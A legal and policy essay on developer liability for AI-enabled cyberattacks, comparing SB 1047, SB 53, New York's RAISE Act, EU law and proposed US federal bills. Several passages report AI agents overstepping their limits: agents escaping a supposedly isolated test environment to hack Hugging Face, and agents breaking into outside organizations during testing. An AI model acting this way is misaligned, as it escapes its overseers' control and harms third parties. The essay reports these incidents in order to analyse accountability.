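# Should AI developers be liable for major cyberattacks carried out with their models?

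## What SB 1047 would have required and what the law says now

The liability of AI developers for cyberattacks carried out with their models became a legislative dispute in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. The disasters it covered included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted narrower laws, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own, but none of these gives a company that loses money in a cyberattack a new claim against the developer. Such a company still has to rely on ordinary tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation.

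In the typical case, a criminal group uses a commercial model to break into an electricity company's control systems and blacks out a city. The group is guilty, but it operates from abroad, or nobody identifies it, or it has no money that a court can reach. The electricity company and its customers are the victims. The developer trained the model and can pay. There may also be a deployer between the developer and the attacker, a business that built a service on the model and sold access to it.

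In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. In an agent incident, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself) breaks into a system without anyone telling it to. With no criminal to blame, the possible defendants are the developer, the deployer and the user. The laws below treat the two situations very differently.

### Four concepts from tort law

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis of a later California bill, lists the elements: the defendant had a duty to use care, the defendant breached it, and the breach was the "proximate or legal cause" of the injury. Under strict liability, if the plaintiff proves that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, the defendant must pay no matter how careful it was. American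 courts reserve this rule for a few categories, such as certain products and abnormally dangerous activities.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts applying current law are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding a model, and the industry's norms for all of these are still forming.

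In a misuse case, the developer's most natural defense is that the criminal's act was an intervening cause, meaning a later act that may break the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Much depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after a string of burglaries may still be liable for the next one.

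The economic loss rule deserves more attention in the AI debate. Under this rule, plaintiffs usually cannot recover damages in negligence for financial loss unless they also suffered injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied it to businesses near Aliso Canyon that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away for months, and the businesses recovered nothing in negligence for those losses. A bank that cannot process payments for a week after a cyberattack is in much the same position.

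### Whom and what SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models, which somebody had trained further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill treated whoever did the training as the developer, not users or startups that built services on somebody else's model.

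The developer's duties extended to derivatives of its model, including unmodified copies and copies stripped of their safeguards. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Read literally, though, the bill oddly counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a hacker's cheap retraining of a downloaded model arguably fell outside it.

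The bill's central term was "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, caused by "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack".

- "Caused or materially enabled", the phrase that introduces all the critical harms, brought in a model that merely helped a human attacker. The bill did not define "materially".
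- "Conducting" covers a model that carries out the intrusion itself, whether or not a criminal set it going.
- "Precise instructions" covers the adviser's role, and it is narrower than it looks. A model that drafts convincing phishing emails, or finds a flaw that a human team then exploits in its own way, has arguably given no instructions for an attack at all. A catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity might have filled the gap.
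- "Critical infrastructure" meant systems, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. Power grids fit easily, and a large bank or hospital network probably would.
- "Damage" had no definition and no restriction to property. The text also allowed for a "series of cyberattacks", so the losses from a long ransomware campaign might have added up to the $500 million.

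A separate clause extended the bill beyond misuse to harm caused by models acting with limited human oversight. Mass casualties or $500 million in damage counted as a critical harm if such a model caused them through conduct that would have been a serious enough crime for a human.

The definition excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. The second was harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

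The exclusion for public information has the most bearing on hacking, because so much hacking knowledge is public. An earlier draft had counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, objected that the bill might then not cover a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could just as easily have stabbed them himself. The committee substituted the test of publicly accessible information, which it admitted was "imperfect". That test covers information a model outputs, so it would have given a developer a strong defense if the model had only explained a well-known exploit, but little protection if the model itself had broken into the grid, even with textbook techniques.

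### The duty of care

Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, section 22603(b) required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against such harm and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions back to the model. Section 22603(c) banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers also had to undergo yearly outside audits, sign compliance statements, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

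Section 22606 listed factors for a court to consider in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had faithfully followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer that matched its competitors would have had a good argument but no guarantee, because the bill contained no safe harbor, which would have protected developers from liability if they met a stated standard.

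### Who could sue, and for how much

Only California's Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximums would have been ten times as high.

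Under SB 1047, a developer could have been penalized for breaching its duty even if the harm that resulted was much less than $500 million. That figure described the disasters the developer had to guard against.

The percentages did not limit a developer's total liability, because the Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and injunctions, and the bill set no ceiling on the damages. It left unclear whose losses those damages would measure and whether victims would receive any of the money. The committee's summary of the June draft had described them as damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text lacks those words. The penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund. Developers could not have avoided this liability by contract, because the bill would have voided any term of service that waived it or shifted it to customers.

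SB 1047 would not have given victims a new right to sue. The only private lawsuits it would have authorized were by employees who had suffered retaliation for reporting dangers. Section 22608 preserved all existing rights and remedies, however, so the electricity company could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim. The bill might have strengthened that claim indirectly, because California's Evidence Code presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and thereby causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

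The enrolled text of SB 1047 based every important duty on "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk", which are negligence terms, so it is wrong to describe the bill as strict liability for AI developers, as people often do. The California Chamber of Commerce came close to that description when it complained, in a passage the committee quoted, that an earlier draft had liability "automatically defaulting to the developer" and not to the user who meant harm. The provision closest to strict liability was the ban in section 22603(c), which a careful developer might have broken by releasing a model whose danger its tests had missed. Even then, the prosecution would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable.

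For comparison, a bill before the Rhode Island General Assembly would impose true strict liability, making developers of covered models liable for injuries to non-users "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". But it would apply only where the user neither intended nor could have anticipated what the model did. It would therefore cover incidents in which an AI agent acts unexpectedly, but not a customer's deliberate attack on a power grid.

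### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its threshold, which was based on cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

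Newsom did not give liability as a reason for the veto, so the veto does not amount to a verdict on developer liability. His message did not specifically object to the duty of reasonable care, the Attorney General's powers or damages, although his general worry about curtailing innovation could cover all three. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but did not specify whether a careless developer would count as a bad actor.

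### SB 53

A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and listed provisions dropped to meet opposition, including independent audits and a maximum penalty of $10 million.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but places most duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Any developer above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours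 if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. It sets no standard for the framework a company must publish, so a company that publishes a weak one and follows it has complied. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can collect it. As before, existing legal remedies remain available.

SB 53 also changed the definition of catastrophic risk, which matters more for cyberattacks than the smaller fines do. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The hacking clause covers a model that engages in a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It does not apply when a person directs the attack and the model helps. The separate clause on "expert-level assistance" is limited to chemical, biological,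 radiological and nuclear weapons. So a gang that used a model to black out a city, the case SB 1047's cyberattack clause described, would mostly fall outside SB 53. The exception would be an attack in which the gang set a goal and left an agent to do the rest, though a court would have to decide how little human involvement counts as "no meaningful" involvement.

Most agent incidents also fall outside the reporting duty. If an agent breaks into a company, injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the break-in is not a critical safety incident unless the agent also deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

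### New York's RAISE Act

As originally passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act addressed misuse in more detail. It included a rule on intervening cause, preserved in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would have counted as the developer's doing only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated it. These conditions were demanding but could have been met.

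Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the whole article with a near copy of SB 53 and removed the rule on intervening human actors. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

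The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its procedural rules are somewhat tougher than SB 53's, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowing a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write further rules. But it gives developers more protection from liability. One clause rules out any private right of action under the act, and another preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor", such as the hacker in a misuse case, was responsible for the harm.

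| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a large fine-tune | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Cyberattack threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage; one attack or a series | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage; single incident | Same as SB 53 |
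| Attack that a human directs | Covered | Mostly outside | Mostly outside |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents in 15 days | Same, with reports in 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages on top | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

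### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bears directly on private lawsuits. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

TechNet, an industry group, warned that this amounted to strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and only removed a theoretical defense that no one appeared to have used in California. The committee's argument is stronger, because the statute still lets a defendant contest causation and foreseeability and point to the comparative fault of others. If an AI agent causes harm, the plaintiff still has to prove negligence, but the defendant cannot escape liability by arguing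 that the AI acted alone. AB 316 changes very little in misuse cases, because the developer will blame the person who misused the model.

Older statutes may have more effect in the near term. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving an AI agent, and Axios interprets this as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law.

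### The European Union

The EU's AI Act demands more of developers than SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's code of practice lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess, so the duties cover misuse as well as agents that get out of control. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines go to public funds, and the Act gives victims of an attack no claim for damages.

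The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into outside organizations during testing in the summer of 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information that October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies".

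Its legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The EU has dropped part of its plan on compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept liability based on negligence but made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed the link between a developer's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims therefore remain a matter for each country's law, and countries differ on whether they compensate purely financial loss, a kind of loss that cyberattacks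 cause. French law can compensate it, while Germany's general negligence rule mostly does not.

The new Product Liability Directive remains, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the producer's liability, which weakens the argument that the attacker was an intervening cause. Courts have not yet decided whether a model is "defective" because it carried out a criminal's instructions.

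Most victims of a cyberattack cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can recover for death, injury and psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. A patient hurt when an attack disables a hospital's equipment might have a case against the developer, but the directive does not cover the hospital's own losses or those of banks and electricity companies.

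## The case for holding developers liable

SB 1047's supporters began with the fact that attackers are hard to deter. A ransomware gang already risks prison and lawsuits, but it attacks anyway because it does not expect to be caught. Mackenzie Arnold argued in *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to the US Senate for the Institute for Law & AI, that more liability for such attackers would change little because the law cannot do much to deter people who knowingly break it.

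The developer is easier to influence, and it can reduce the risk. Before release, it can test whether a model can break into a network. It can train the model to refuse requests to do so, watch for customers who seem to be planning an attack, close their accounts, and limit its most dangerous models to vetted customers. The bill's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, argued that many leading developers already did this kind of testing voluntarily, so they could meet a legal duty to do it.

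Suppose a better system for spotting criminal customers would cost a developer $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is $20 million a year, so the system is worth building. But the saving goes to power companies, hospitals and their customers, while the developer pays the whole cost. If the developer had to pay for the attack, it would have a financial reason to build the system.

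If the gang cannot pay and the law does not require anyone else to, the victims bear the loss themselves. Arnold believed that those best able to prevent an attack and compensate its victims should be responsible for both.

The incentive argument and the compensation argument support different laws. A developer that would have to pay $500 million will be careful regardless of whether the money goes to the victims or to the state, so a fine is enough to create the incentive. Compensation requires that the victims get the money. SB 1047 included no new claim for victims, so it did much more for incentives than for compensation.

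Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig backed it in an open letter in August 2024. The campaign conceded on its website that existing models could not yet cause disasters on the scale the bill addressed, but argued that models trained in the following couple of years might, and that developers should take precautions before then.

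### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could have had to pay under the bill, so its position carries some weight. In a letter to the California Assembly on July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. The company agreed with the bill's supporters that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it named large-scale cyberattacks among those risks.

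Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The draft at the time required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe and to consider guidance that state agencies had yet to write. It also let the state sue for large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices. But it argued that best practices in AI safety were still being researched, and that officials might well require measures that did not work. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and had found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

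Anthropic proposed three rules instead:

- Every company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate what was in it.
- Before a catastrophe, the state would enforce little more than honesty, by punishing companies that published no plan or misrepresented how well they followed it. Anthropic made an exception for imminent catastrophic risks.
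- After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

An advantage of this scheme is that legislators do not have to agree on how dangerous AI is. A company that thinks the risk is imaginary can spend nothing on it, and will pay only if it turns out to be wrong. But standards are still immature, so a court deciding after a blackout whether a safety plan met "best practices" would face the same uncertainty as a regulator deciding beforehand. The court would at least know which attack had happened and could ask about the relevant safeguards. Anthropic also had an interest in this scheme, because a rule that judges every company by the quality of its safety plan favors a company that wrote one early.

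Anthropic's letter contrasted AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court would hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, however, can in principle train its model not to take part in destructive behavior, and therefore has a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

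The comparison is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can also see what customers ask for and cut them off, which a laptop maker cannot do after the sale. It is less persuasive for an open-weight model. The developer can train that model to refuse too, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away, leaving the developer with about as much control as the laptop maker. Supporters of liability would reply that the developer chose to release the weights.

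The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's proposals. It dropped the planned agency, narrowed the penalties the state could seek before any harm, and made the quality of a developer's safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. On August 21, 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain of this. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He still worried that mandatory audits could bring back prescriptive rules and that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred. But he counted the link between liability and safety plans among the bill's main benefits.

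In the August letter, Amodei also warned that if a state requires only transparency, companies can declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore wanted a stronger incentive as well, and suggested liability for catastrophes, private regulators or rules on insurance. His warning applies to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which came later and contain none of these measures.

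### Does the criminal break the chain of causation?

A developer's lawyers would answer all of this by arguing that the attacker's crime was an intervening cause. Arnold accepted that courts applying existing law might well agree, and that they might also treat a criminal's alterations to the model as an intervening cause.

Under negligence law, a foreseeable crime by someone else does not always excuse the defendant, as with the landlord's broken lock. Developers would find it hard to call an AI-assisted cyberattack unforeseeable, since they test their models for hacking ability and publish the results. Anthropic told the governor in 2024 that serious misuse might be one to three years away. However, courts could reasonably disagree about whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger such as the electricity company, which never bought anything from it.

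In the statement, Arnold recommended that Congress make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. He argued that some harms are so grave that those who create them should bear the cost by default, and noted that Congress had already imposed strict liability on companies that release hazardous chemicals into the environment.

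Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and the developer could still argue that the attacker caused it. The chemicals precedent, the federal Superfund law, allows a similar defense. It imposes strict liability for hazardous releases but excuses a careful defendant if an unrelated third party was the sole cause of the release and the defendant had taken precautions against foreseeable acts by third parties. A law based on Arnold's proposal would have to expressly rule out a criminal's attack as a defense.

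Arnold's recommendation of joint and several liability matters almost as much. If a court blames the gang for 90 percent of a blackout and the developer for 10 percent, and each owes only its own share, the victims collect a tenth of their losses, because the gang will never pay. Under joint and several liability, they can collect everything from the developer, which can then pursue the gang for the other 90 percent. The compensation argument depends on this rule, which is also the feature developers have most reason to fear.

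Arnold warned that if developers were strictly liable only for stolen models, a company could escape liability by publishing its model for anyone to download. The statement suggested extending strict liability to open-weight models while offering a safe harbor, or covering only the largest developers.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has since put a similar idea into a model bill for legislators to copy. If a frontier model causes catastrophic harm, the bill treats developing it as an ultra-hazardous activity and makes the developer, but not deployers or users, strictly liable for all of the harm. It also rules out the defense that a model "acted on its own", which would help the victims of an agent incident. In a misuse case, the dispute would shift to whether the model or the criminal caused the harm. The institute's companion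 bill on product liability would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, and would void contracts in which a frontier developer shifts its liability onto its business customers.

### Why hacking law fits AI agents badly

Congress took up the argument in 2026, after a series of agent incidents. In the best-known incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). There was no criminal to blame, so the question of intervening cause hardly arose. The obvious law to apply was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking.

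Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incidents, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. The CFAA, however, depends on intent. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. No one at OpenAI told the agents to break in, and the law has no settled way of treating an agent's "knowledge" as the company's. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, since such laws are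 supposed to be technology-neutral.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after the second or third the conduct is at least "knowing". This is a good argument that the break-ins are now foreseeable, which would help a plaintiff in a negligence case, but it is weaker as a reading of the CFAA. Prosecutors have to prove that a company knew one of its agents was inside a particular computer at the time, and a company may not know this even if it knows that its agents sometimes hack.

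The same difficulty arises in civil court. The CFAA lets victims sue only someone who has violated the act, and it expressly bars claims for negligent software design. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm also proposed strict liability where an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death. That rule would cover patients seriously injured or killed when an attack disables a hospital, but not a bank that lost only money.

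### The AI Agent Accountability Act and other federal bills

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, took a simpler view. An AI agent is a product, he said, and if a company makes it recklessly and it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. On October 1, 2026, he and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. A report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out how it would treat the two groups it covers:

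- **Operators**, those who run an agent, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

The legal test for developers would largely solve the intent problem, because it depends on what the company should have known about its agent's abilities, not on what anyone knew about a particular break-in. Any developer that tests its best models for hacking skill, as large developers do, knows they have it. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That negligence standard would be unusually low for a crime, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

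There is some doubt about how easy liability would be to prove. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), published just before the announcement, said that Hawley's bill would make companies liable for "reckless design". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care. A company that tests its own agents, as OpenAI was doing in July, would be both operator and developer, so prosecutors could choose the easier test.

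The bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general enforce it. How it would treat misuse is less clear. The developer's test could apply when a criminal uses an agent to attack a power company, since the safeguards might have failed there too. The bill would probably not cover a criminal who only asked a chatbot for advice and did the hacking himself, because it is about agents. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said that the senators had "announced" the bill, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it.

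Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, seeking comment before formal introduction, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft addresses harm that developers' agents cause, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. This matters for cyberattacks because the victim has usually never dealt with the developer.

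Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the older and broader AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents had testified that chatbots harmed their children. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, endorsed it. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists the possible claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability. A deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, which would steer lawsuits toward the company with more control over the model.

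The AI LEAD Act would again let developers blame the hacker, which weakens it for victims of a cyberattack. Its negligence provision, quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), requires that the developer's lack of care be "a proximate cause" of the harm. The bill does address a practical problem with the other proposals, which is how to sue foreign developers. They would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, and could not deploy their systems there if they refused, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. That would help a victim start a case against a Chinese developer, though not necessarily collect any money.

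### Polls on SB 1047

Supporters of liability often say the public agrees with them. The polls on SB 1047 are weak evidence of this, because the results depended heavily on how pollsters described the bill. In the summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, asked Californians about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. A majority supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll that described it as creating a new state agency and potentially fining small startups billions of dollars. That poll found far less support.

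The Chamber's description was more misleading than the institute's, because the bill's cost thresholds excluded the vast majority of startups. But the institute's question left out costs and concerned developers who had already failed to take precautions, and few people would want to excuse them. Neither question addressed whether a developer should pay for an attack that a criminal chose to commit.

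## The case against developer liability and what opponents propose instead

Many opponents of SB 1047 thought it was wrong in principle to hold a toolmaker liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit. Writing in Time in August 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would either close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the bill would force developers to act defensively.

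In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) expects AI to become as basic to society as telephone service and electricity. Phone companies do not compensate the victims of telephone fraud. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it over a customer's misuse of electricity. Ball thinks American law protects these companies because people use their services for almost everything, so holding them liable for misuse would come close to holding them liable for the harms of civilization itself. He also thinks AI would strain the legal test of foreseeability, because a machine that can do any intellectual task can foreseeably help with almost any crime.

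The foreseeability objection is a good one against a general liability rule, but weaker against a rule about cyberattacks, because developers already test their models for that danger. A law can limit liability to a short list of harms, as SB 1047 did. The telephone comparison is also imperfect, because federal wiretapping law largely prevents phone companies from listening to calls, while AI developers already scan customers' requests for signs of abuse. Ball acknowledges that the government regulates phone and power companies heavily, so his argument supports replacing liability with some other kind of oversight, not leaving developers alone.

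Ball also has practical objections to lawsuits. Only about half of the money that American tort defendants pay reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, the victim's easiest target would be Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. Supporters of liability see the developer's ability to pay as an advantage, and even half of a judgment is more than a victim will get from a gang that nobody can find. But Ball is right that a developer's ability to pay has no bearing on who was at fault.

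### Open-weight models

Liability worries open-weight developers most, because they have the fewest ways to avoid it. After a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see who is using the model, stop users from removing its refusals, or recall the copies.

Ball argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open-weight developers, because a developer can always protect a closed model better, and a plaintiff could always point to a closed competitor that had done more. SB 1047 partly supported this worry, since it directed courts to compare a developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

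If developers must pay for crimes that others commit with their published weights, a cautious company will not publish them, which would also hurt defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for flaws in its network without sending confidential data to an outside company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argued that access to weights helps people identify and patch flaws quickly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Senator Wiener that open models also increase competition and let governments and the public examine them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also criticized SB 1047's effect on open source.

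Supporters can reply that reasonable care does not require the greatest possible care. A court weighs a precaution's benefits against its burdens, and the burdens of keeping a model closed include everything that defenders, researchers and small companies would lose. The court could find it reasonable to publish a model that barely helps hackers but not one that can black out a city. Liability would then end open release only for the most dangerous models. Opponents doubt that it would work so neatly, because a company has to decide whether to publish before it knows how a jury will judge that decision years later. The company also gets little of the benefit that openness brings to others, so even a modest risk of a huge judgment could persuade it not to publish.

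SB 1047 included provisions meant to address some of these concerns. Anyone who retrained a covered model beyond the bill's fine-tuning threshold would have taken on the developer's duties for the new version. The final text would have required developers to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they controlled, so they would not have had to recall downloaded copies.

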